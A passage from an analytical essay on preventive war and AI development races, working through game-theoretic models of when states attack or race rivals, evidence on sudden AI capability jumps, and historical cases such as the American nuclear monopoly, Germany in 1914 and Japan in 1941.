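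How much the lag matters depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, the firms race however short the lag is. If it is high enough, pacing can last with any lag. In between, pacing can last only if the lag is below a certain limit, so more openness about unreleased models would help. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as staff of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

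The paper models firms rather than states, although it suggests that its results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Profits are a poor stand-in for national security, and a foreign government would be much more reluctant than a company to let in evaluators its rival trusted. But the same mechanism applies to states, since a state also gains more from cheating if it can hide its progress for longer.

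### How far behind China is

Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The estimate compares only released models, using an index that combines many tests. The true gap would be 14 months if the most advanced American model stayed internal for seven months longer than its Chinese counterpart, and zero if the Chinese model stayed internal for seven months longer.

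The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 a gap of four to eight months between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. This differs from the gap between China and the United States, though the two are easily confused because China's best-known models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. American companies also publish open-weight models, and a Chinese developer can keep its best model to itself, so a change in how companies release their models could alter the open-weight gap without changing which country is ahead.

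The AI Futures Project also assumes a lead of four to eight months, and Gan's figure of six months comes from that assumption. The agreement among these figures is less reassuring than it seems, because none of them measures what each country has not made public.

Even an accurate figure would not show whether the leader has enough time to respond. Ignoring diffusion, Gan calculates the smallest lag that would give the leader the 6.89 months it needs at the start of a pause.

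| Follower's compute relative to the leader's | Lag needed for an agreement to start |
|---|---|
| Equal | 11.6 months |
| Half | 7.3 months |
| A quarter | 4.9 months |

A seven-month lag would be long enough if China had a quarter of the leader's compute but slightly too short if it had half. Estimates of compute therefore matter as much as estimates of the lag. The comparison is rough because Gan measures the lag in months of progress after AI has begun to automate AI research. A month of progress at that stage may bring much more change than a month did between 2023 and 2026.

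### Whether better monitoring prevents an attack

Monitoring can calm a rival that would otherwise fear the worst, but it can also help an attacker choose what to strike and when. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the openness needed to verify an agreement can endanger the state being inspected. Gan cites this argument but includes only the financial cost of monitoring in the model, so agreements may be harder to reach than the dates above suggest.

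The condition for a worthwhile attack, qh > 2w, can include both effects. Suppose that after an alarm a government puts the danger from its rival's project (h) at 30 per cent. A cyberattack has a 40 per cent chance of success (q) and a 2 per cent chance of starting a major war (w). Attacking is worthwhile, because qh is 0.12 and 2w is only 0.04. Now suppose inspectors find no violation, which reduces the danger to 5 per cent, but learn enough about the rival's networks to raise the chance of success to 60 per cent. Then qh falls to 0.03, and attacking is no longer worthwhile. If the inspections had raised the chance of success above 80 per cent, attacking would still be worthwhile, even though the inspectors had found no violation.

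This favours inspections that reveal as little as possible that would help an attacker. Inspectors could report a country's total number of chips, for example, without publishing the layout of each site. But some disclosure is unavoidable. Secrecy saved some Iraqi nuclear sites from bombing in 1991, and an agreement requiring states to declare all their data centres would remove that protection.

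Monitoring does not help prevent war if the rival really is about to become dangerous. In Bas and Coe's model, a rising rival can protect itself by hiding its progress. In Dong's, the rival gets through the dangerous period only because its opponent mistakes its delays for innocent ones. In both cases, clearer information would make war more likely, at least once the rival was close to success. Clearer information might still deter the rival from starting its programme, as in Debs and Monteiro's model, but only if the threat of attack is credible at that time.

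Secrecy can also deter an attack. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) considers a strong state that would attack a weaker rival only if the rival had no weapon to retaliate with. By refusing inspections, the weak state can keep the strong one unsure whether it has the weapon, and so may not need to build it. Jelnov and his co-authors get the opposite result. Their strong state attacks to destroy the weapon and does not fear it, so more ambiguity never makes the weak state less likely to build. An unfinished AI project resembles this second case because it cannot yet protect its owner. A finished system that could retaliate would be closer to Baliga and Sjöström's case, and its owner might gain from letting rivals overestimate it.

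## What sudden jumps in capability do to the timing

In the earlier example, state A was pulling ahead of its rival and did best to attack after 3.8 years. It could plan that far ahead because both states grew smoothly, so it knew roughly how strong each would be on any date. But a breakthrough in AI might close the gap within weeks, and A would have spent years building a lead it never got to use.

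### Adding a jump to the calculation

Suppose that the rival, B, has a yearly hazard rate of 0.3 of making a decisive jump, after which A can no longer win. A jump is one more way for A to lose its opportunity, so the hazard adds to the original k of 0.1 and makes it 0.4. A should still attack when p′ = k(p − 0.5), which now becomes

p² − 0.2p − 0.4 = 0.

The positive solution is p ≈ 0.74, which A reaches in about 1.3 years. Planning to attack then is worth 0.14 today, half the value A could expect when no jump was possible.

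If A kept to the old date, B would have a 68 per cent chance of jumping before A attacked. The old plan would be worth 0.09, slightly less than the 0.10 from attacking at once. Even with the new date, B has a 32 per cent chance of jumping first.

So far the jump only takes away A's opportunity. If B could also use its new strength to take something worth J from A, the condition for attacking would be

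p′ = k(p − 0.5) + 0.3J.

At the start, p′ is 0.12 and k(p − 0.5) is 0.04. A should therefore attack immediately if J is more than about 0.27, roughly a quarter of the prize. A government that fears domination by a rival with superintelligence would put J much higher.

All of this assumes that A knows the hazard rate. The best date is very sensitive to it:

| Yearly hazard of a jump by B | Best date to attack | Chance that the jump comes first |
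|---|---|---|
| 0 | in 3.8 years | 0 |
| 0.1 | in 2.5 years | 22% |
| 0.3 | in 1.3 years | 32% |
| 0.6 | in 0.5 years | 27% |
| 1.1 or more | now | 0 |

Experience can't narrow this range much. With a hazard of 0.3 a year, the chance of seeing no jump is 5 per cent over ten years but 55 per cent over two. Only the last few years of AI development look much like the present, so the absence of a decisive jump is compatible with almost every row of the table.

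The best date also depends on how uncertain A is about the hazard. Suppose A thinks the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 0.6. The average is still 0.3, but the best date is now 2.3 years away instead of 1.3, because each year without a jump makes a hazard of zero more likely. If the hazard is zero, A attacks a year and a half too early, and if it is 0.6, B has a 75 per cent chance of jumping before A attacks. A might instead take a year without a jump as a sign that B is getting close, as in Bas and Coe's model, where the hazard usually rises as a programme makes progress. The date the formula gives is no more reliable than the government's beliefs behind it.

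### Who jumps, and who expects it

A jump by the stronger state has quite different effects from a jump by the weaker one, and in both cases the effects depend on whether the other side expects the jump.

| | The other side expects the jump | The other side does not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger state jumps | The weaker state has more reason to attack now, though at poor odds. | The weaker state learns of the jump when it is already too weak to attack. |
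| The weaker state jumps | The stronger state brings its attack forward. | The stronger state keeps to its later date and may lose its chance. |

The pressure to attack rises most when a weaker state is about to jump in capability and its stronger rival knows it. The stronger state then has both a motive and good odds. In the example, this moves A's best date from 3.8 years to 1.3.

If only A is expected to jump, the two sides' incentives diverge. Suppose A has a yearly hazard of 0.3 of a jump that would make victory certain, and B has no chance of one. A should then wait until it jumps, for up to 4.8 years. B's expected payoff from fighting today is 0.2 if its losses from war are 0.2. That payoff would become negative if A's chance of winning rose to 95 per cent, so B would want to act before then.

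An unexpected jump in capability can't prompt an attack beforehand, and afterwards an attack may come too late. In the game that Patell and Guest use, B has no further chance to stop A once A has its decisive advantage. Mazarr makes a similar objection to MAIM, arguing that whichever side reaches superintelligence before it is hit can block the other's strike.

An unexpected jump can also leave an attack worthwhile but make waiting riskier. Suppose that after two years, when A is about four times as strong as B, a breakthrough doubles B's strength overnight. A's chance of winning falls from 80 to 67 per cent, so an attack is still worthwhile. But A now has to worry that B will have another breakthrough next month. A government that had felt no hurry would suddenly have to decide in a crisis whether to attack.

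Governments may be slow to expect a jump even if researchers expect one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers, who have no experience of superintelligence, are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Dismissing it would reduce the risk of preventive war, but might also make them careless about losing control of their own systems.

### Why the most tempting attack may be impossible

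Under Powell's condition, war is more likely when power shifts further and faster. Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, point out that a faster shift also leaves less time to attack. They study alliances rather than technology, and ask why states so rarely start preventive wars to stop their enemies from allying, although few events change the balance of power as much.

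In their model, two states try to form an alliance against a third, the target. Each period begins with an attempt, which succeeds with probability f. If it fails, one of the would-be allies offers the target a share of whatever is in dispute for that period, and the target either accepts or goes to war. War is worth w a period to the target before the alliance exists and a smaller amount, w′, afterwards. The most the allies can offer is the whole prize for one period, and the target will turn down even that if

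f > (1 − δ)(1 − w) / [δ(w − w′)].

If δ = 0.9, w = 0.6 and w′ = 0.3, the threshold for f, the chance that the alliance takes effect in each period, is about 0.15. When f is 0.1, the allies can prevent war by making concessions to the target. Above the threshold, the target attacks as soon as an attempt to form the alliance fails, so the chance of war is 1 − f. That chance jumps to about 85 per cent just above the threshold, then falls to 50 per cent when f is 0.5 and 10 per cent when f is 0.9. The target still wants to stop an alliance that forms very quickly, but the alliance has usually taken effect before the target can attack.

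The fall in the risk of war depends on the allies always making one attempt before the target can respond. If the target could attack before that attempt, it would do so whenever f was above the threshold, and greater speed would never bring peace. Benson and Smith's result therefore depends as much on surprise as on speed. They treat secrecy as a way to achieve a very high f, and cite the Franco-Russian alliance of 1894, which the two countries put into effect secretly.

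Would-be allies may also do better by slowing down. Benson and Smith argue that this helped to unify Germany peacefully in 1990, when the Soviet Union had about 400,000 troops in the east. West Germany gave Moscow large loans, agreed to limit the unified country's army to 370,000 and accepted a relaxed timetable for Soviet withdrawal. They think NATO moved too fast with Georgia. NATO announced in April 2008 that Georgia would become a member, and Russia invaded in August. This case is less convincing because the announcement set no date for membership, and part of the evidence for Russia's motive is a claim President Medvedev made to his troops three years later, when he had reason to defend the invasion.

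Applied to AI, the model suggests that a rising state is safest if it advances slowly enough to compensate its rival or finishes before the rival can react, and that speeds in between are the most dangerous. Allies can agree on a timetable, but AI developers may not be able to choose how fast a breakthrough takes effect. A state that tries to move too fast for its rival to react, and fails, may end up advancing at the speed most likely to provoke an attack.

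### Racing to deploy first

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses "pre-emption" in yet another sense, to mean deploying AGI before a rival does. Economists use the word in a similar way when one firm enters a market ahead of another. The model includes no attacks, but it is relevant to timing because it explains why a state might refuse to wait even if waiting would make AGI safer.

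Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it and π the chance that it is safe. If it is not safe, both states lose D, whoever deployed it. Let S be the share of V that goes to the state that comes second. The state that deploys first can expect

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the other can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both. It therefore cancels out when a state compares leading with following, and the state prefers to lead if

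V > I / [(1 − 2S)π].

If π is 0.5, I is 1 and S is zero, each state prefers to deploy first once V is above 2. But if D is 10, deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above 12. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". If V is 6, for example, deploying first is worth −3 and following is worth −5, so each state deploys although both would be better off if neither did. Raising D to 100 moves the upper threshold to 102 but leaves the lower one at 2, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without deterring either state.

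Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The harm from nuclear war lowers the expected value of striking but not of waiting, so a larger D makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan points out that the thresholds would be the same if V moved in jumps, since they do not depend on how V reached its present level. A jump still affects the timing, because it can carry both states over the threshold at once. If V went from 1.5 to 6 overnight, two governments that had been content to wait would both want to deploy immediately. Tan leaves the best date for deployment to later work.

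The expected loss from catastrophe no longer cancels out if a state thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose a state puts its own π at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4. With D at 10, leading reduces its expected loss by 1, which covers the cost of deployment, so it would want to go first even if AGI had no other value. A larger D then makes the race worse. A state that trusted its rival's safety work more than its own would instead have a reason to wait.

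Tan sees the model as consistent with what happened in 2024 and 2025, when AI development accelerated in the United States and China while researchers were warning of extinction. This is weak support, because governments that didn't believe the warnings would have behaved the same way.

Sharing the benefits would work better than warnings. In the example with D at 10, the second state would need about 45 per cent of the prize for deployment to be delayed until it was worthwhile for the two states together. Monitoring helps while both states are far from AGI, because a leader that knows it is safe from being overtaken can take its time. Near the end, monitoring may backfire, because a state that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

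### What changes if the rival might hold back

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), reaches a different conclusion about catastrophic risk. In its game, two countries choose at the same time between a cautious and an accelerated approach to AGI. The country that gets AGI first receives W and the other receives L. If only one accelerates, the cautious country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

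Suppose W is 10, L is 2 and x is 0.2. If both countries are cautious, each can expect 6. A country that accelerates alone can expect 8.4 − c, so mutual caution is stable if c is greater than 2.4. In general, the condition is

c > (0.5 − x)(W − L).

Below that level, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country accelerates regardless of what the other does. Above it, neither has a reason to abandon caution as long as the other stays cautious.

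If the rival accelerates, however, this model reproduces Tan's result. A cautious country's expected payoff is then 3.6 − c, and an accelerating country's is 6 − c. The difference is 2.4 however large c is, because the country bears the shared risk either way. The main disagreement is therefore about what the rival does. Tan assumes that a race is under way, so the rival deploys even if the state doesn't. Abraham and colleagues also consider a rival that would hold back, in which case the country's own acceleration creates the danger.

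The two models also differ on whether caution is safe. In Abraham and colleagues' model, AGI brings the catastrophic cost only if someone accelerates, whereas in Tan's model any deployment carries some risk. The winner-takes-all prize that Tan stresses matters less to the disagreement, because even if L were zero in the example, mutual caution would still be stable for any c above 3.

A jump enters the RAND model by definition, because Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a discontinuous change from existing AI. In an extended version, AGI arrives in each round with probability h. Until then, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress. Let C be what each earns per round if both are cautious, and F what one earns by accelerating alone. If countries choose one approach and stick to it, mutual caution is stable when

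C − F > [h/(1 − h)] × [(0.5 − x)(W − L) − c].

An approaching jump in capability can make a race more or less likely, depending on how dangerous both governments think the jump would be. When c is 1, caution becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Its payoff per round must exceed that of acceleration by at least 0.16 if h is 10 per cent, and by at least 1.4 if h is 50 per cent. The effect reverses when the risk is high. When c is 3, caution can be sustained even if its payoff per round is lower than that of acceleration, by up to 0.07 if h is 10 per cent and up to 0.6 if h is 50 per cent.

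The states also have to agree about that danger and trust each other's promises, since mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium even when c is very large. Roussel and colleagues note that a moratorium is stable in more cases when states are less certain which of them is ahead. A visible jump by one side could remove that uncertainty when restraint matters most.

The models by Tan and by Abraham and colleagues don't let a state attack its rival. Root adds pre-emptive strikes to the sabotage game described earlier and finds that both these strikes and "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs increase instability. Root finds that repeated play also increases instability, whereas Abraham and colleagues find that it can sustain cooperation if the countries are likely to meet again and caution brings them enough benefits in the meantime.

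If an attack is added to Tan's example, the shared catastrophe no longer cancels out, because the attack may prevent it. Suppose a cyberattack lowers the attacker's payoff by 0.5 and has a 40 per cent chance of permanently stopping a rival that would otherwise deploy. With D at 10, the expected payoff from attacking is −0.5 − 0.6 × 5 = −3.5, so the attacker does better to deploy first, for −3. With D at 100, attacking is worth −30.5 and deploying first is worth −48. A government that took extinction seriously could therefore have a reason to sabotage its rival, whereas in Tan's model it only has a reason to race. The reason for sabotage is much weaker if the attack would only delay the rival, as most attacks on nuclear programmes have done.

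### How smooth AI progress has been

How urgent this is depends on how likely a jump is. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, shows little sign of one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that the index has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, across many orders of magnitude. Each 2.7-fold increase in compute, or an equal improvement in algorithms, adds about 6.5 points.

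Steady growth in inputs has so far produced fairly steady progress. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, the index should rise by about 17 points a year. Epoch AI has measured a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024.

Scores on a single test can still jump suddenly. Suppose a task has 20 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes the task 12 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. Anyone watching only this test would think there had been a breakthrough, even if the model's error rate had been falling steadily. An index of many tests of varying difficulty smooths out such jumps. This makes it a better guide to the general trend, but it could hide a sudden advance in one dangerous skill.

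The strongest reason to expect a real break in the trend is that AI systems may begin to speed up AI research. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its AI model, Claude, writes more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merges into its software. But Anthropic describes AI that can fully build its own successor as a future possibility. Code is also only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise in the lines of code each engineer merged per day between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. But technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own productivity gains at only 1.4 to 2 times, though Anthropic has reported a gain of roughly four times.

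Cunningham and colleagues ask when this feedback would become self-sustaining, so that progress would keep speeding up even without more researchers or chips. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and research improves the algorithms again. The strength of the loop is the product of its links. They estimate that a 1 per cent increase in research effort yields roughly a 1 per cent increase in algorithmic efficiency. If y is the proportional gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch index, the loop sustains itself when

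1 × y × 6.5 > 1,

or when y is above about 15 per cent. Their rough estimate is 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents, and it has been rising.

The margin is less certain than it looks. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but they also list an estimate that it grows tenfold. If research effort grew no faster than they assume, the tenfold figure would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. In a note for METR (2026), two of these researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

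A more direct test points the other way. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, the models made only small contributions. Contestants had already achieved a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps, an average of just over 4 per cent a step, so many small gains had added up to a very large one. However, the models started from a record that people had already heavily optimised, so few easy improvements remained.

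An acceleration might also be temporary. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55 per cent of its original level, and further improvements can't bring it below 50 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". A rival that saw one begin could not easily tell whether it would last, and might attack to prevent runaway growth that would not have happened anyway.

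The evidence up to late 2026 doesn't support treating a decisive jump as imminent, but it doesn't justify a hazard rate of zero either. A government therefore can't rule out most of the dates in the first table.

### From a test score to military power

Even a real jump in AI capability need not change who would win a war. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI may improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as mathematics, coding and making algorithms more efficient. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

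A sudden jump in AI coding ability would probably strengthen some parts of a state's military power faster than others. Finding flaws in a rival's software is close to coding, so the jump could quickly make cyberattacks more effective. Missile defences and submarine hunting also need sensors, factories and trained crews, which better software alone would not provide.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly produces a better one, might not give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, and would make the owner more likely to lose control of the AI. Delaney sets out the opposing case that chip production and algorithms could still improve by many orders of magnitude, so a small lead has a lot of room to grow.

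A state's power can also jump while its capability improves steadily. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 300 warheads had only a 5 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the attacker gradually raised its chance for each warhead to 99.9 per cent, its chance of destroying them all would be 74 per cent. Like the 20-step task, a disarming strike succeeds only if every part of it does. Fearon's objection that nobody could test such a strike still applies, but a worried rival might act before learning whether the strike would work.

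The best date for an attack also depends on how long it takes to turn a capability into power. Suppose again that B has a yearly hazard of 0.3 of a breakthrough, but needs a year to turn it into weapons. If A can always detect the breakthrough and attack within that year, with no loss in its odds, the hazard gives it no reason to attack early. Its best plan is to attack after 3.8 years, as before, or as soon as it sees the breakthrough, whichever comes first. If A can respond in time in only two cases out of three, the yearly hazard of a breakthrough it misses is 0.1, and the best date is 2.5 years away. A's reason to attack early therefore comes from the jumps it would miss, so the response window matters as much as the chance of a jump.

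A long response window would let A wait, but it would not necessarily prevent a war, because A would then have its strongest reason to attack just after a breakthrough that everyone could see. Similarly, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, states are most likely to risk nuclear war when a rival's leading AI systems are evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion.

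## Whether states have attacked when the theory says they should

No government has yet watched a rival's AI systems rapidly improve themselves, so nobody can test that prediction directly. But governments have often seen a rival arm faster than they did or come close to building a powerful new weapon, and had to decide whether to attack.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. American officials knew the monopoly would end, though most expected it to last longer. The models suggest these years were a good time for a preventive war, but the United States did not start one.

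The American nuclear monopoly gave the United States a limited advantage. It had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. In May 1949, a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender. American planners also expected the Soviet army to overrun much of western Europe. An attack would probably have started a long war instead of ending the rivalry. In the example based on Fearon's model, raising the declining state's cost of war from 4 to 5 removed its reason to attack.

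NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war partly for this military reason and partly because many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The officials who drafted it wanted a large military build-up, so they had a reason to make the alternatives look bad. But they evidently expected the moral objection to matter to other officials, since the public would not see the paper.

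The Soviet Union did not behave quite as the theory predicts either. A rising state should avoid provoking its rival until it has caught up, but the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, more than a year before it had a bomb. The United States responded with an airlift. Paul Avey's book *Tempting Fate* treats the standoff as one of several cases in which a state without nuclear weapons challenged one that had them.

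### A second American opportunity

Bas and Coe suggest that Washington thought it could put off the decision. This may help explain why the United States did not attack during its nuclear monopoly, but not why it also held back in the early 1950s, when it again had a large lead that it expected to lose. Van Evera's *Causes of War* uses this period to test window theory, his name for the claim that sharp changes in relative power make war more likely.

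American defence spending rose from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, or from 4.6 to 12.8 per cent of national output. In late 1950, General Omar Bradley thought the United States might lose a global war. By 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was speaking of America's "much greater power".

American policy became bolder at the same time. In 1950 and 1951, the United States planned only a mild response to a Soviet attack on Berlin, but from 1952 it planned to fight a general war for the city. In September 1953, Eisenhower asked Dulles whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the most favourable moment. Eisenhower did not start one, and Van Evera counts this as a test that his own theory failed.

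He gives several reasons for the restraint. American leaders expected their superiority to give way to parity, not inferiority, so they had little fear of losing their independence. They also expected a war to be costly and their allies to disapprove, and Soviet policy softened after Stalin's death. A fading lead may therefore make a government more willing to risk war without making it choose one. Fearon's model does not capture this difference, because its declining state can only accept an offer or fight.

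### China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964

The United States also considered attacking China's nuclear programme before China had a bomb. In July 1963, President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

A State Department study of April 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack. An attack might also miss facilities that American intelligence had not found, and would at best delay China's nuclear program. In September, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than have the United States launch an unprovoked attack alone. China tested one the following month.

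The officials had doubts about both the danger (h) and the chance of success (q) in the earlier condition, qh > 2w, and they also feared a wider war (w). Their doubts about success were reasonable. American analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike based on that expectation might have hit the wrong plants.

This case is stronger evidence against the theory than the monopoly years are. China could do far less damage to the United States in 1964 than the Soviet Union could have done to western Europe in 1948, and the United States could have limited an attack to a few sites. American leaders still did not attack, mainly because they did not think a Chinese bomb would be decisive.

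### Germany in 1914

Supporters of the theory often cite Germany's decisions in 1914. During the July crisis, the chief of the general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said that Germany would "never hit it again so well" because France and Russia had not finished expanding their armies. In early 1918, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, who had been chancellor in 1914, called the conflict a preventive war "in a certain sense". A common account, summarised in Military Strategy Magazine, attributes both Germany's promise to support Austria and its later attack to fear of falling behind in the arms race. That motive is preventive, and the magazine puts "preemptive" in quotation marks when it describes the attack.

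Historians disagree about how much this motive explains. In the 1960s, Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders used the crisis to pursue expansion. Dale Copeland, in *The Origins of Major War* (2000), agrees that they wanted a major war, but thinks their reason was fear of Russia's long-term growth. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spreads the responsibility more widely among the European powers. Many recent historians still give Germany a central role but no longer explain the war by its choices alone.

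Van Evera takes a position between deliberate war and accident. He thinks Bethmann saw an opportunity too small to justify choosing war with Russia and France, but large enough to justify risking it to crush Serbia. If so, German policy in 1914 resembled American policy in the early 1950s, except that Germany's gamble failed.

Bethmann's words are weak evidence. By 1918 he had lost office under pressure from the generals, and in the same remark he mentioned the military's claim that Germany could avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later. Moltke's statement is better evidence because he made it during the crisis, but he was arguing for war, so he also had a reason to exaggerate the danger of waiting.

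Germany's fear of Russia's growth, which gave it a motive for preventive war, also gave Russia a motive to pre-empt. General Nicholas Janushkevich later explained that Russian leaders knew Germany wanted war before Russia completed its armaments programme in 1917. They therefore thought war was inevitable and that mobilising late could be disastrous.

Both sides probably overestimated the value of attacking. Van Evera (1984) quotes Alfred von Schlieffen, who drew up Germany's war plan, as saying that "Attack is the best defense". In 1914 the French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned that France would lose 15 to 20 kilometres of territory for every day it delayed mobilisation. Van Evera suggests that a general who understood the strength of the defence might have warned of a loss only a tenth as large. If they did overestimate the value of attacking, Germany's window of opportunity was mostly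 an illusion, and the theory can explain the decision only in terms of what leaders believed.

### Japan in 1941

Japan's leaders had better reason to think their position would worsen. Japan began a large naval build-up in 1937, and the United States did not respond in earnest until 1940. Japan therefore had a brief advantage in the Pacific that it expected to lose between 1942 and 1944. In July 1941 the United States cut off Japan's oil, leaving Japan with enough for two years at most. Admiral Osami Nagano told colleagues in September that Japan still had a chance of winning but was getting weaker while its enemy got stronger.

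Japan's leaders also described a commitment problem. General Hideki Tojo feared that the United States would use an agreement to gain strength and attack once the balance had shifted. In October, Prime Minister Fumimaro Konoye thought a compromise was possible, but Tojo objected that it would take too long to arrange.

Historians disagree about whether the shift in power was enough to cause the war. The United States imposed the oil embargo after Japan moved into southern Indochina, and was willing to restore trade if Japan withdrew from there and from China. Japan could therefore have reduced its weakness by giving up conquests. In *Myths of Empire* (1991), Jack Snyder attributes Japan's refusal to domestic politics, in which groups such as the army and navy supported each other's plans for expansion.

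Van Evera replies that no other explanation accounts as well for Japan's haste, or for its decision to attack a country with about ten times its industrial power. On 30 October, two ministers asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days. Van Evera also thinks a delay until spring 1942 might have prevented the war, because Japan's plans depended on a German victory in Europe, which looked less likely by then.

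Japan's decision to go to war supports the motive in the models better than it supports their assumption that states calculate carefully. In Fearon's model, the declining state knows its chance of winning, but Japan's leaders seem never to have seriously discussed theirs at the conferences where they decided on war.

### Do states jump through windows?

Richard Ned Lebow asked this question in the subtitle of *Windows of opportunity* (1984). Van Evera describes Lebow's view as somewhat sceptical. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler are also sceptical, and suggest that the rising state is more likely than its rival to start a war. By contrast, the historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

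Van Evera replies to Lebow that states do attack because of closing windows, but usually misjudge them. He thinks about ten of the wars he discusses might not have begun without a real or imagined window. He counts Japan's attack on Russia in 1904, Israel's on Egypt in 1967 and America's on Iraq in 1991 as successes. His longer list of failures includes France in 1792 and 1870, the United States in 1812, Germany in both world wars and Japan in 1941. These wars are not a random sample, but they give a government that thinks it has one last chance to attack little reason to expect success.

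Copeland also finds that they have, at least for major wars. In his theory, dominant but declining military powers start such wars, and they take greater risks when their decline looks deeper and harder to avoid. A state facing several great powers needs clear military superiority before it attacks, because it may have to fight more than one of them, but if there are only two great powers, one may attack when they are nearly equal. He tests the theory on the world wars, Cold War crises and earlier wars going back to ancient Greece. Most of these cases are wars or serious crises, so they are better evidence of how states reached the brink of war than of how often declining states stayed away from it.

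Schub (2017), in *Unfair fights*, asks which shifts in power are most dangerous. In Fearon's condition for an attack, δp2 − p1 > (1 − δ)²c, the right-hand side is the same whether the rising state starts out weak or strong. Schub changes this by assuming that a weak state does its opponent less harm in a war, and that governments dislike the greater uncertainty of a war between equals. Both assumptions mean that a smaller shift is enough to make a strong state attack a weak one.

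To isolate the effect of cost, suppose δ is 0.9 and c is ten times the rising state's initial chance of winning. If that chance is 40 per cent, c is 4, and the declining state attacks if it expects its rival's chance to rise by about nine percentage points. If the initial chance is only 10 per cent, c is 1, and a rise of just over two points is enough. If c had stayed at 4, this weaker rival's chance could have risen by more than five points without provoking an attack.

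A poster presenting the study describes how Schub tested this idea on 113 cases involving rivals with nuclear programmes, along with 16 shifts in capability among major powers. He compared each pair's military spending and controlled for shared borders, type of government and the expected duration of the shift, among other things. He then compared the predicted risk for two levels of inequality:

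| Example of the balance | Declining state's share of the pair's capabilities | Predicted chance of preventive conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt and Iraq, 1976–2002 | 44% | 16% |
| United States and Iraq, 1987–2000 | 98% | about 37% |

The difference of 21 percentage points is large, and the effect of inequality is statistically significant at the 99 per cent level. But the model predicts no preventive conflict in nearly two thirds of cases as unequal as the United States and Iraq. China in 1964 was one such case.

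Schub considers his result good news for the United States and China, because nearly equal states need a larger shift in power before they fight. But most of his evidence concerns nuclear programmes, and his result poorly fits the two best-known preventive wars between great powers. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 attacked opponents whose combined resources exceeded their own. Even under Schub's model, a state might attack a near-equal if it expected AGI to cause an extremely large shift.

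### The cases missing from the record

Historians can find the wars governments fought more easily than the ones they avoided. In Fearon's model, a rising state may prevent an attack by handing over nearly everything for a year. If that worked, the record would show a generous settlement but perhaps no evidence that anyone had considered war. A rival that expected an attack might also never start the programme that would have provoked it.

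Schub acknowledges a version of this problem. States do not acquire nuclear programmes at random, and the balance of power may influence which states try. If weak states start programmes against a much stronger enemy only when they are unusually determined, the weak states he observes will be more prone to conflict than the average weak state, and his estimate will overstate the danger of unequal power. If weak states start only when they have a good way to avoid attack, his estimate will understate that danger.

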